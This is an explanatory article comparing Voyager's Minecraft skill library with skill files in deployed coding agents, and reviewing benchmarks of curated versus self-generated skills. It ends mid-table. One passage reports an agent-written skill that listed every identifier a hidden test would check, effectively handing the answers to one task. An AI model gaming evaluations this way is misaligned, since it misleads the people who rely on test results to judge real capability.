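# What Game Skill-Library Results Imply for Real-World Self-Improving Agents

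## What is a skill library, in a game and in a deployed agent?

A skill library stores reusable procedures, called skills, and gives a software agent a way to find and use the ones that fit a new task. Each skill can be program code, written instructions or both. The agents discussed here run on large language models. The model reads a description of the situation and writes what to do next. A surrounding program, called the harness, gives the model its tools, files and memory, runs its actions and returns the results.

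The best-known early skill library belongs to the Minecraft agent in *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which writes small programs, tries them out in the game and keeps the ones that work. Coding agents on the market now store procedures too, so one might infer that if a growing library made the Minecraft agent better, it should also make a deployed agent better. This inference treats the game as a proxy, a task that researchers study in place of another because it is cheaper or easier to measure. How far the inference holds depends on how closely the two settings match.

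"Self-improving" here means only that material stored from an agent's earlier attempts makes its later attempts go better, usually without changing the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Voyager is a clear example because it ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model that Wang and colleagues could use only by sending it text and reading the reply, so they could not adjust its weights. Voyager kept everything it learned outside the model and fed it back as part of the model's input, which is a form of in-context learning. Deleting the library would therefore return the agent to where it started. Some other systems train a model on records of past runs, but that is a different way to improve and needs its own evidence.

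### One task through Voyager's loop

Minecraft has no set goal. Players explore a generated landscape of blocks, gather materials and make better tools from them, progressing from wood to stone, iron and diamond. Wang and colleagues show one round of Voyager's work on making a stone shovel, and their pseudocode specifies the steps before and after that round.

The task comes from an automatic curriculum, a procedure the system uses to choose its next practice task based on what it can already do. In Voyager, this is a prompt to GPT-4 that lists the agent's inventory, nearby blocks, position, and the tasks it has completed or failed. Details such as health and time of day are added only after the agent has finished fifteen tasks. GPT-4 must pick something new but not too hard and phrase it as one short order, such as crafting one stone shovel. It must also avoid any task whose success can't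 be confirmed from the player's status. This excludes placing, building, planting and trading, which are a large part of what people do in Minecraft.

Voyager then searches its library. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a general suggestion for how to do the task, and the system converts that suggestion, together with any feedback from the game, into an embedding. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate model computes from text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Every skill already has one, computed from a short description of its program. Voyager gives GPT-4 the five programs whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Because the comparison uses meaning rather than exact wording, a search about shovels can return a program for making a stone pickaxe. Voyager repeats the search in every round, since new feedback changes the query.

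Given those programs, GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function built from primitives, which are basic actions that the designers supply, such as `mineBlock`, `craftItem`, `smeltItem` and `killMob`. One call to `mineBlock` finds blocks of the right kind within 32 blocks of the agent, digs them out and collects them. GPT-4 never steers the character directly, and it never sees the screen because the version that Wang and colleagues could use took only text.

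The first attempt at the shovel fails. The agent gets messages that it cannot make sticks because it needs two more planks, and cannot make the shovel because it needs two more sticks. These messages are unusually helpful because the designers added lines to the primitives that print the cause of a failure to the game's chat. GPT-4 reads the messages and adds the missing branch. The new version counts the sticks; if there are too few, it counts the planks, and if there are too few of those, it gets more before crafting anything. GPT-4 also gets a different kind of feedback from the program interpreter, which stops with an error when the code is invalid. In another published example, GPT-4 had tried to craft an "acacia axe", which does not exist in Minecraft. The error message included the item and the line of code, and the next version made a wooden axe.

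A new function can run without errors and still fail its task, so a verifier must decide whether the task succeeded. The verifier can be a program, a model or a person. Voyager uses self-verification, in which a language model makes the judgement. A second GPT-4 call receives the task and the agent's state after the run, and returns some reasoning, a verdict of true or false, and, after a failure, advice for the next attempt. If the task is to obtain a shovel, the verifier can simply check whether the inventory contains one. Other tasks require inference. In one example from the verifier's prompt, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the agent has killed a zombie. A false acceptance occurs when a verifier passes work that failed. In Voyager, this would add a program to the library that does not do what its description says.

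If the verdict is success, Voyager stores the program. GPT-3.5 describes the program in at most six sentences, and the system embeds that description so that later searches can find the program. After four unsuccessful rounds of code, Voyager adds the task to a list of failures and the curriculum proposes another, though it can return to the failed task later. Failure does little harm because, when the character dies, the software revives it nearby with everything it was carrying.

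Later skills can call earlier ones, which is known as composition. The published program for catching fish calls `craftFishingRod` if the agent has no rod, and the one for smelting iron calls `craftFurnace`. Composition could make a library more than a list of recipes, and it is why the designers tell GPT-4 to write generic functions that assume little about the inventory. GPT-4 only partly follows this instruction. The stored skills include `catchFiveFishSafely` and `mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0`, which hard-code the quantity from the original task.

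One of the printed programs, `craftWoodenPlanks`, has a more serious flaw. It looks for a log in the inventory and, if it finds none, calls `mineWoodLog` to get one. It then chooses the plank type from the original search result without searching again, so an agent that starts without a log mines one and then tries to craft a plank with no name. A check after a single run that started with a log would miss this, because the agent would get its planks. Voyager's pseudocode has steps for adding and retrieving skills but none for revisiting old ones.

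Wang and colleagues report that an agent using this loop discovered far more items than rival agents did. They also ran ablations, removing one part of the loop at a time to see how much the result depended on it.

### What deployed agents keep

Agents at work store a more mixed collection of things, and the vocabulary is looser. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, offer a definition that covers both settings. They write a skill as

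S = (C, π, T, R)

where C is the applicability condition, a yes-or-no function of what the agent observes and what it wants; π is the policy, which maps observations and history to an action or to a call to another skill; T is the termination condition, which settles when the skill has finished; and R is the interface through which other software can call it, with a name, inputs and outputs. In the shovel program, π is the JavaScript and R is the function's name with its one argument. C and T lie mostly outside the program, in the embedding search and in the GPT-4 check, and the definition allows for that.

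The same definition separates skills from tools, plans and memories, which people often group with them. A tool is a single fixed operation, such as searching the web or writing a file. A plan breaks down one task and usually disappears when the session ends. A memory records what happened or what is true, while a skill records how to do something. In practice, these categories overlap. A script that an agent writes for one job and saves for the next is much like a tool the agent made itself, and a written workflow (which tools to call, in what order, what to do when a result is missing) is effectively a skill.

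The most common package for such material is a folder containing a file called `SKILL.md`. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, follow an open standard for these folders. The file opens with a few lines of metadata, most importantly a name and a description of what the skill does and when to use it, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder can also hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents, and templates. According to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, Codex requires the name and description. In Claude Code every metadata field is optional, though Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* recommends including the description.

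OpenAI's *Build skills* includes a small example skill that handles dice for tabletop games. Its description covers rolling dice and reporting the results. Its body has four steps: read a request such as `3d6` as three six-sided dice, call a tool named `roll_dice` once for each die, report each result in order, and add up the total. The body ends with an instruction not to invent or reroll a result. The tool is on a separate server that supplies live data and controlled actions. So `roll_dice` has the same role as `craftItem` in Minecraft, and the skill is the procedure built on top of it. Unlike Voyager's skills, which a JavaScript interpreter executes line by line, this procedure is written in English, so a language model has to read and follow it, and may do so differently from one run to the next.

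Scripts remove some of that variation. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* recommends code because it does the same thing every time, and adds that code can double as documentation. OpenAI instead advises skill authors to prefer instructions unless they need deterministic behaviour or outside software.

Codex and Voyager also select skills differently. Voyager ranks programs by a numerical comparison, while the model in Codex chooses by reading short descriptions. Codex starts a session with only the name, description and location of each skill, and loads the full instructions when the model decides to use one. This approach, called progressive disclosure, saves space in the model's input. OpenAI caps the initial list at about 2% of that space. When many skills are installed, Codex first shortens the descriptions and may then leave some skills off the list.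 Users can also call a skill by name instead of leaving the choice to the model.

In Voyager, people wrote the primitives and GPT-4 wrote every skill. In deployed libraries, some skills come with the product, some come from other users, and many are files that a developer wrote by hand after repeatedly pasting the same checklist into the chat. A curated skill is one that people with knowledge of the field have written or selected. A self-generated skill is one that the agent wrote for its own later use, or that another run of the same model wrote. Both products also offer an option in between, a built-in skill creator that drafts the file from a person's description of the goal. A skill drafted by one company's model can also be used in another company's agent. The developer Simon Willison had Claude Opus 4.5 write a skill for building plugins for his data tool Datasette, then installed it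 in Codex, a rival company's agent.

The closest equivalent to Voyager's loop in these products is a Claude Code command called `/run-skill-generator`. Anthropic built it for projects that are hard to start up, such as those that need a database or a build in several stages. The agent gets the application running from a clean environment, records what worked (the install commands, the settings, the launch script) and saves the recipe as a skill in the project. Later sessions follow the recipe instead of working it out again. Like Voyager, the agent tries things and stores what succeeds, but a person decides to run the command, once per project and again when the build changes, so the agent does not choose what to practice.

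Agents also write memories for themselves. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of standing notes in Claude Code. People write the `CLAUDE.md` files, which hold instructions for a project, and Claude writes its "auto memory" from users' corrections and preferences. Both enter the model's input at the start of every conversation. Claude treats them as context rather than binding rules, and Anthropic directs users who want to block an action outright to a separate mechanism. Such notes tend to grow, and some systems rewrite their records of past attempts into shorter general lessons, a step called consolidation.

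*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,014,000 publicly available skills in a snapshot from spring 2026, compared with about 37,000 in one from January. Nearly 1.8 million came from marketplaces and most of the rest from GitHub, the code-hosting site. The total is on the high side because Li and colleagues removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, and no single agent works with a library of that size. Most deployed skills are short written instructions with no program attached. Of the 767,430 skill folders that Li and colleagues managed to download, 59.9% contained only a `SKILL.md` file, and the median length of that file was roughly 1,200 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), or a couple of pages.

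### The two settings side by side

| | Voyager in Minecraft | Deployed agents such as Claude Code and Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | The system's own curriculum | Mostly a user's request |
| Actions | JavaScript over primitives that the designers supply | Shell commands, file edits, and tools on outside servers |
| Feedback | Game messages written to explain failures; interpreter errors | Command output, error messages, test results, a user's corrections |
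| Verifier | A second GPT-4 call that reads the agent's exact state | Varies: a test suite, a run of the application, the user's judgement, or none |
| Stored item | A program, indexed by a description of it | Instructions with optional scripts; project notes; memories |
| Author of the stored item | GPT-4 | People, the model, or the model on a person's brief |
| Cost of a failed attempt | A few model calls; the character revives with its belongings | Anything from a wasted draft to a faulty release |

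The difference in verification is larger than the verifier row shows. In Voyager, a program has to pass a check before it enters the library. A `SKILL.md` file needs no such check, because Claude Code watches its skill folders and applies a new or edited file within the running session. OpenAI suggests that skill writers test a new skill on direct, indirect and incomplete requests, on requests that should not activate it, and on edge cases where it might invent information or take an unsupported action. These tests cover more than Voyager's check, which admits a program after one successful run, but they are voluntary and take a person's time.

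The last row bears on what an agent can safely learn by trial and error. Voyager can attempt a task four times, die in the process and lose only model calls. One of Anthropic's sample skills runs a test suite, builds an application and pushes it to production. Its metadata includes a setting that stops Claude from starting it unprompted. A failed run of that skill could affect the application's users, and the harness has no general way to undo its effects.

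## Which parts of the Minecraft agent produced its results?

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and allowed 160 rounds per run. A round is one request to GPT-4 for code, followed by one execution of that code in the game. They ran each method three times and counted the distinct items each agent collected or made.

No language-model agent could play Minecraft without modification at the time, so the Voyager paper adapted three agents built for text tasks. ReAct has the model write out its reasoning before it acts. Reflexion adds written reflection on past mistakes. AutoGPT splits a large goal into subgoals and works through them. In this version, it treated a subgoal as finished once the code ran without an error. All three were told to explore the world and get as many items as possible.

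Voyager found 63 distinct items, 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT, its best rival. In the published item lists, Voyager's three runs produced 63, 58 and 67 items and AutoGPT's produced 11, 22 and 25, while Reflexion found five each time and ReAct found at most four. Voyager's worst run had more than twice as many items as AutoGPT's best, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap, even with only three runs.

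The speed results are weaker evidence than the item counts that Voyager outperformed AutoGPT. Wang and colleagues report that Voyager made its first wooden tool 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, its first stone tool 8.5 times faster and its first iron tool 6.4 times faster. AutoGPT's average for iron was 135 ± 103 rounds. But three runs that all end by the stated limit of 160 rounds cannot average 135 with a standard deviation above 43, so either some runs went past the limit or the 103 is not a standard deviation. The item list for AutoGPT's first run also contains no tools, although the results table lists three successes out of three.

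Neither comparison shows why the Minecraft agent outperformed AutoGPT, because AutoGPT lacked the automatic curriculum, the self-verification and the library. We need the ablations to separate the effects of these three components.

### Taking out the model and the verifier

In one ablation, GPT-3.5 wrote the code while GPT-4 still chose the tasks and judged the results. When GPT-4 also wrote the code, Voyager found 5.7 times as many items. Everything else in the loop, including the library, depended on a model that could write working game code.

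A newer model would not necessarily improve the agent. Wang and colleagues got roughly the same performance from the June 2023 version of GPT-4. In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) put GPT-4o into the system and changed the prompts as little as they could. Over three runs, it took 11, 19 and 25 rounds to make wooden, stone and iron pickaxes respectively, compared with 6, 11 and 21 in the original, and one run still had no iron pickaxe when the experiment stopped at round 30. Smyth and Suglia suspect that the original prompts suited GPT-4 in particular. If so, some of Voyager's performance came from the fit between the prompts and one model, and would not automatically carry over to another.

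Removing self-verification cut the number of items Voyager obtained by 73%, even though it still had its curriculum and library. Applying that cut to the headline figure leaves about 17 items, slightly fewer than the average of 19 for AutoGPT, the strongest rival.

The verifier, though, both keeps bad programs out of the library and determines when the agent moves on, and the 73% loss reflects both roles. Without the verifier, the agent spent four rounds on every task, even when the first attempt worked, so a 160-round run had room for only 40 tasks. The full system could move on after one successful round. Some of the loss must therefore come from rounds wasted on completed tasks, but the experiment cannot separate this waste from the effects of missing advice or bad programs in the library.

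A verifier is also not enough by itself, because it is useful only if the agent sometimes succeeds. Reflexion had Voyager's self-verification module, the game's messages and the interpreter's errors, but it had no supply of tasks that it could manage, and it found only five items per run. When Wang and colleagues gave Voyager its tasks in random order, the item count fell by 93%.

The researchers also tested the agent without the game's messages and, separately, without the interpreter's error messages. The full system beat both reduced versions. They judged self-verification the most important kind of feedback, but gave no percentage for the effect of removing either of the other two.

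### What the library added

Wang and colleagues don't report a percentage drop in items for removing the library either. They say the agent tended to plateau in the later rounds without it, because it could no longer build new skills from older ones. The best numbers on the library's effect are the times taken to reach particular goals. The first four rows below are from the original world, where the library starts empty. The last four are from a new world, where Voyager kept its library but started with an empty inventory and had 50 rounds per task. Each figure is an average over the successful runs.

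| Goal | AutoGPT | Voyager without library | Voyager | Speed-up from library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 92 rounds | 7 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Stone tool | 94 | 9 | 11 | 0.8 |
| Iron tool | 135 | 29 | 21 | 1.4 |
| Diamond tool | never | never | 102 (1 run of 3) | – |
| Diamond pickaxe, new world | never | 36 (2 runs of 3) | 19 | 1.9 |
| Golden sword, new world | never | 30 | 18 | 1.7 |
| Lava bucket, new world | never | 27 | 21 | 1.3 |
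| Compass, new world | never | 26 | 18 | 1.4 |

In the original world, the library made little difference to how quickly Voyager made the early tools. This is as expected, since the library can hold only a handful of programs after ten rounds, and a stone tool takes few steps to make. For iron tools, the library cut the average from 29 rounds to 21. AutoGPT averaged 135 rounds, though that number is shaky. If it is accurate, the rest of Voyager's design produced a 4.7-fold speed-up over AutoGPT, and the library added a further factor of 1.4.

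The new world is a better test of the library because the agent starts with a full one. With the library, the average across the four tasks fell from about 30 rounds to 19, a speed-up of roughly 1.6 times. The speed-up for the diamond pickaxe is probably higher than the reported 1.9 times, since the 36-round average without the library leaves out the run that failed. The library mostly saved time on these tasks, as the version without it still solved 11 of the 12 trials, against 12 of 12 for the full system.

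Wang and colleagues also gave AutoGPT access to Voyager's library. AutoGPT solved none of its 12 trials without the library and four with it, while Voyager without a library solved 11. The rest of Voyager's design therefore did much more for the success rate than the library did. The curriculum does not explain this gap, because GPT-4 split each task into subgoals for both agents. Self-verification is the main listed component that still differed between AutoGPT and Voyager without its library, which is consistent with the large drop when Wang and colleagues removed it. The two agents also had different prompts and retry rules, so the comparison does not isolate the verifier. AutoGPT's improvement with the library still suggests that the stored programs were useful to an agent that had not written them.

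Each average comes from only three runs, so the gaps between them are uncertain. If the published ± figures are standard deviations, the gaps for iron tools and the lava bucket are each about one standard error, which chance alone would often produce. The golden sword's gap is a little under two standard errors, and only the compass, at nearly four, stands out clearly. The library version was faster on all four new tasks, which would happen one time in 16 if the library had no effect and the tasks were independent. They are not quite independent, because all four require iron. The single diamond tool is even weaker evidence, since two equally good agents could easily produce one success in three runs against none in three. The library probably helped on long tasks, by somewhere between a quarter and a factor of two, but its effect on short ones is unknown.

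The new tasks were also similar to what Voyager had practised. None of the four items appears on its lists from the original world, but one run had already made a diamond sword and a clock, and a clock uses the same recipe as a compass with gold in place of iron. The test shows transfer to a new map and to similar recipes, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of work.

The rounds a library saves must be weighed against the rounds spent building it. If an agent spends 160 rounds building a library and then saves about 11 rounds per task, it has to do about 15 tasks to make up for the rounds it spent. That figure assumes the agent practised only to fill its library. Voyager also collected items while it practised, so its practice had some value of its own.

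Poor retrieval probably does not explain the modest effect. In 96.5% of 309 test searches, the five programs Voyager retrieved included the right one.

### When people write the library

In most later experiments with game agents, a skill library helped. The size of the benefit varied, in large part because the experiments removed different parts of the agent.

*ODYSSEY* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave a Minecraft agent a library at the start instead of having it write one. The library has 40 primitives, against 18 in Voyager, and 183 compositional skills built from them. Part of it came from Voyager, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents that act in physical and simulated worlds. The programs check their own prerequisites, so the code already contains the order of steps that Voyager had to work out. If the agent calls `mineDiamond` without an iron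 pickaxe, for example, the program calls `craftIronPickaxe`, which in turn ensures that it has the materials it needs. *Parallelized Planning-Acting for Efficient LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Minecraft* (2025) describes a designer-written library that works the same way, and presents the resulting drop in calls to the model as one of its main benefits.

Liu and colleagues ran five basic tasks 120 times each. Their agent, Odyssey, had a diamond within ten minutes in 92.5% of runs and within fifteen minutes in all of them. This is far more reliable than Voyager, which made a diamond tool in one of three runs. But Odyssey's result mainly shows that its designers wrote good programs, while Voyager's shows how often GPT-4 could write such programs itself.

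Without the library, the agent's model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, largely failed to write code that would run. The library makes up for an ability that a model this small lacks. This fits Voyager's own ablation, in which switching to GPT-3.5 greatly reduced performance.

The model still mattered when the library was supplied. On thirteen harder tasks, such as fighting particular monsters or raising animals, the plain 8-billion-parameter model with Odyssey's library succeeded in 43 of 104 trials. After extra training on questions and answers drawn from a Minecraft wiki, it succeeded in 72 of 104 with the same library. Voyager, running on the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini, succeeded in 24 of 39. Liu and colleagues describe their agent as comparable to Voyager with GPT-4, but they never ran Voyager with GPT-4 because they estimated it would cost thousands of dollars per experiment.

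The most careful test of a supplied library is in NetHack, a dungeon game with more than 50 levels, in which one mistake can end a run. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) wrote 78 Python skills, such as `explore` and `fight_melee`, and compared them with basic game commands across 14 models. Both kinds of agent had the same map memory and inventory tracking, so the difference in results comes from the available actions. With skills, average progress was 2.9 times as high, but it rose only from 0.69% to 1.98% on a scale where winning is 100%. The cost per game fell by 86% because one decision by the model could set off many moves. GPT-5 reached the fourth level in 84% of games with skills and in 3% without.

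These gains are much larger than the library's effect in Voyager, probably because a NetHack agent without skills has to choose individual steps and keystrokes, while a Voyager agent without its library still has primitives such as `mineBlock`. Those primitives would count as skills in the NetHack study, so Cupiał and colleagues measured something closer to their value than to the library's. Wang and colleagues ablated six of Voyager's design choices, but not the primitives.

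The NetHack study also suggests why Voyager coped so well without a library. Agents that could use both skills and basic commands made 95% as much progress as agents with skills alone, and losing a whole family of skills generally hurt them less than it hurt the skills-only agents. In one game, a guard in a vault demanded that the agent drop its gold, and no skill covered this. GPT-5 used basic commands to drop the gold and walk out, then went back to `explore`. Voyager always had a similar fallback, since GPT-4 could write a program from primitives whenever it had no stored one.

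### When the agent writes its own

Voyager generated its own library, so the closest later comparison is *EvolvingBrain* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than Odyssey. Its agent plays a set of training tasks, writes instructions based on its successes and failures, and retries the tasks with those instructions to see whether the problems recur. The library then stays fixed during the test. On a benchmark of Minecraft tasks, average success rates over three runs rose from 68.8% to 78.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from 69.8% to 79.4% for Kimi K3, and from 57.7% to 73.0% for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B.

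The gain on current models is real, but it can't be attributed entirely to the library. The full system also keeps a running summary of each task and decides at every step whether the agent needs guidance, while the plain agents did neither. MMSkills, a rival method that also gives the agent skills, raised Qwen's score by 12.2 points but Kimi K3's by only 0.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 1.3. For strong models, then, how an agent builds and uses its skills seems to matter more than whether it has any.

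Odyssey also fits the pattern of libraries helping weak models most, but in NetHack the advantage of skills generally grew with model size, from 1.7 times the dungeon depth for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 3.0 times for a 70-billion-parameter one. One possible reason is that larger models are better at choosing among ready-made skills, but gain little from their extra ability when they have to play one keystroke at a time.

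Some recent systems train the model's weights alongside the library. *Skill1* (2026) did this on simulated household tasks. With the same base model and training budget, the success rate was 97.5% with the library and 80.9% without it. Removing the library lowered success by more than 28 points on tasks that required several steps in order, such as finding an object and heating it. This matches Voyager, where the library helped with iron tools but not stone ones. *SkillRL* (2026) reports a 20% drop without the initial round of training on worked examples, so preparing the model matters in these systems too.

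*Skill-V* (2026) isolates the effect of library growth better than any of these. It held the trained model fixed and changed only the library. Success was 88.99% with the starting library and 95.30% with the version expanded and corrected during training, so the additions and revisions together raised success by 6.3 points. Voyager only added programs, so its results cannot show how much of such a gain comes from revising old skills.

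### A ranking

Randomizing the order of Voyager's tasks reduced the number of items it found by 93%. Using a weaker model to write code reduced it by 82%, and removing self-verification reduced it by 73%. This ranking is uncertain because each figure comes from three runs and depends on the particular replacement used. A sensible fixed list of tasks or a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 would presumably have reduced the count less.

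The library mattered less than all of these. Without it, Voyager still made iron tools in every run and solved nearly every new task, but took about 1.6 times as many rounds. The library probably matters more as tasks get longer, since Voyager's progress without it plateaued late in the runs. The game's messages and the interpreter's errors mattered less than self-verification, but the published numbers are not enough to tell whether they mattered more or less than the library.

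This ranking holds for a model that can already write working programs from good primitives. For Odyssey's small model, which could not do this, the library was essential. The ranking leaves out the primitives because nobody tested Voyager without them, though the NetHack results suggest that they would be near the top.

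## Do skills that agents write for themselves help on real work?

Voyager's skill library let it finish long Minecraft tasks in fewer rounds. Researchers have since tested skills on tasks in law, finance, medicine, software and office work, and the results depend mainly on who wrote the skills. Skills written by people raise success rates considerably, while those that agents write for themselves have added much less and lowered scores in one benchmark. But most of these tests left out the practice and repair that Voyager's library depended on, so how each experiment had the agent write its skills matters a lot.

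### Skills written just before the task

Besides counting public skills, Li and colleagues built a benchmark called SkillsBench. They chose its 87 tasks, which span eight fields, from 400 submissions. They estimate that a specialist working without AI would need one to four hours for 53 of the tasks and more than four hours for another 28. Each task runs in a container, an isolated copy of a computer system that starts out the same every time, and a fixed test script checks the result. A run passes only if it satisfies every check.

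Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness. Each combination attempted every task three times without skills and three times with curated ones. The curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain depended on the harness as well as the model. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but only 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

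The gains were largest where a task needed a specialised procedure. One task was to identify flood risks from American streamflow records. Agents without the skill improvised, for example with simple thresholds, and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill provided the standard statistical method, the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, and the function calls to apply it, which raised the pass rate to 68.5%. Natural science tasks gained 28.8 points overall. Software engineering tasks gained only 11.6, probably because models already know a lot about programming.

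A typical public skill would probably help less than the curated skills did, because Li and colleagues took theirs from the top quarter by quality and rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Still, agents did worse with the curated skills than without them on 13 of the 87 tasks. In the cases they examined, the skill often called for an elaborate method where a simpler one would have worked, or pointed the agent to a tool that the agent could not debug.

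For the self-generated condition, Li and colleagues split the work between two sessions. The first agent received the task and Anthropic's skill creator, and was told to write skills for this type of task but not to solve it. A second agent, which could not see the first one's reasoning, then attempted the task with those skills. They tested three combinations of model and harness, with both parts of each combination coming from the same company.

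| Agent | No skills | Self-generated skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with their own skills than with none, by 8.1 to 11.5 points. A few of the runs with self-generated skills are missing, but even if all of them had passed, they would add no more than about three points to any row. Claude Code also ran at a higher reasoning-effort setting with its own skills than without any, which, if anything, should have helped it.

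An earlier version of SkillsBench, with 86 tasks, put the average effect of self-generated skills at −1.3 points, which is close to no effect. People still cite that result widely. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026), for example, cites SkillsBench as finding no average benefit. The current version of SkillsBench shows a clear loss, though on only three combinations.

### Why the scores fell

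Li and colleagues looked for causes in the records of runs where results differed greatly between conditions. The most common problem was that agents never opened the skills. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they examined, the agent never listed, read or mentioned the skills.

In Claude Code, the two sessions ran one after the other in the same container, and writing the skill could interfere with the task. One task was to convert a 3D scene to another file format. The skill-writing agent produced a correct file and checked it, but saved it in a temporary folder because its instructions were not to solve the task. The log ends while the agent is still writing the skill, so the run failed. Claude Code passed the same task both with curated skills and with no skills.

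When an agent did use a generated skill, it could repeat the skill writer's mistakes. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the generated skill stated firmly that the scan was in millimetres and included a script to convert the units. In two runs, the agent used the script without questioning it and gave a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill warned against this assumption. However, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test ten days later to accept the millimetre reading too, so the mistake may be due as much to an ambiguous task as to the skill.

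The clearest success came from a skill that was not really reusable either, because it gave the answers to one task. The task was to stop a web page's layout from shifting, and the agent that wrote the skill could inspect the environment in which the second agent would work. Its skill named the faulty components, listed every identifier that the test would check and gave an order for the fixes. The agent that used the curated skill, which offered only general guidance and measuring tools, failed.

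These causes explain why the skills did not help, but they don't explain the whole loss. A skill that an agent never opens cannot mislead it, so if most Codex and Gemini CLI runs ignored the skills, their pass rates should have stayed near the no-skills level instead of falling by about 11 points. Interference between the two sessions does not explain the fall either, since those agents used skills written beforehand. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some failures came from faulty measurement, and a dozen runs chosen for their extreme results can't show how common each cause was. The result is good evidence that these skills were not useful, but weaker evidence that writing skills lowers an agent's pass rate by ten points.

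### Would practice have made the skills better?

Voyager tested and repaired its programs before storing them for later tasks. The SkillsBench agent had instructions not to solve the task, so it wrote down a procedure it had not followed to the end, and the benchmark then used the skill only on that task. Testing might have improved the skill, and reuse on later tasks might have justified the effort of writing it.

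Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make part of this objection in *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, and they built a benchmark of 187 tasks to study skill writing separately. One model writes skills from a code repository or a set of long documents, and a different model, MiniMax-2.5, uses them, so the skills are not strictly self-generated. Without skills, MiniMax-2.5 solved 13.8% of the repository tasks and 23.4% of the document tasks within three tries.

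Zhou and colleagues compared five methods of writing skills, each with six different models as the writer. On average, four of the five methods did worse than no skills on both kinds of task. The best method averaged 14.4% on one kind and 25.0% on the other. A few pairings of method and model did better. For example, GPT-5 with one method solved 31.2% of the document tasks. But among 60 results, some would look good by chance.

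The way Zhou and colleagues chose their tasks suggests that repair makes a difference. Before accepting a task, they generated a reference skill and refined it repeatedly using results from the task's tests. They kept the task only if an agent could pass it with the refined skill. So a useful skill existed for every task in the benchmark, but most of the five methods failed to produce one often enough to help. The comparison is somewhat unfair to those methods because they never saw the tests.

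*FinSkillBench* rules out one simple explanation for the poor results, that agents never opened their skills. Bek and colleagues gave nine models 12 types of investment task, such as building a portfolio or estimating losses from a market shock. In the self-generated condition, the agent had 12 turns (exchanges between the model and its harness) to write one to three skills, load them and solve the task. It loaded its own skills in 97.7% of runs. Leaving out one model that scored zero throughout, scores averaged 0.366 out of 1 without skills, 0.371 with self-generated skills and 0.528 with curated ones. The 0.005 gain from self-generated skills is too small to distinguish from zero, and the typical run used twice as many tokens as one without skills.

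Bek and colleagues give two reasons: writing and reloading a skill uses up turns that the agent needs for the task, and nobody has checked that the resulting instructions work. The curated packages contained scripts that people had tested. This matters for portfolio tasks, which need a table of 900 numbers describing how 30 stocks move together. When a model copies such a table into a tool, the last few digits can change, which changes the best portfolio. The curated script avoids this by reading the original numbers directly, but an agent that writes itself a page about portfolio theory still has to copy the table.

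The agents with curated skills therefore had working financial tools as well as instructions, and the gain of 0.162 reflects both. The same packages raised the average from 0.354 to 0.679 in a second harness with a slightly different set of models, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the setup. Bek and colleagues did not test self-generated skills in the second harness.

The effect of self-generated skills also varies between models, though the average is near zero. GPT-4.1 improved from 0.330 to 0.398, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.534 to 0.488. The three models that scored highest without skills all did worse with their own. Some of that decline could be chance, since top-ranked models have often been a little lucky, but the results don't support the idea that stronger models write skills that help them more.

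Bek and colleagues say self-generated skills might still help an agent that keeps them over many tasks and can test and correct them, but they did not study that case.

### Learning over a hundred tasks

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents enough tasks in a row for a skill library to become useful. It has 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. The tasks get harder, and agents can practise skills in earlier tasks that they need in later ones. In finance, the agent starts by finding a company's cash balance in a table, later works out percentage growth, and eventually writes a program that calculates a company's cost of capital. Across the five fields, about 70% of tasks need at least one main skill that appeared in an earlier task.

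After each task, the agent receives its score and feedback from the evaluator, and it can write a new skill or revise an old one. The design answers part of the objection to SkillsBench by adding feedback and repeated use. But unlike Voyager, the agent can't retry a task right after revising a skill, so it finds out whether the revision works only when a similar task comes up.

Guan and colleagues compared this with independent runs, in which they wiped the agent's history and library before every task. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.7 in all five fields. On tasks where both versions produced a valid answer, working in sequence improved the score in 14 of the 15 model-field pairs. When invalid answers were included, it improved the score in 13 pairs, and the average gain was 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1.

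However, an agent that works through tasks in sequence keeps a record of earlier tasks and the feedback on them, as well as its skill library. To separate the effects of the two, Guan and colleagues tested a third version with two models in three fields. This version kept the record but could not create or change skills. The table gives the scores over all tasks, with averages calculated from their results.

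| Model and field | Independent runs | History and feedback only | History, feedback and skill library |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, law | 0.585 | 0.615 | 0.629 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, finance | 0.435 | 0.482 | 0.495 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, healthcare | 0.379 | 0.655 | 0.614 |
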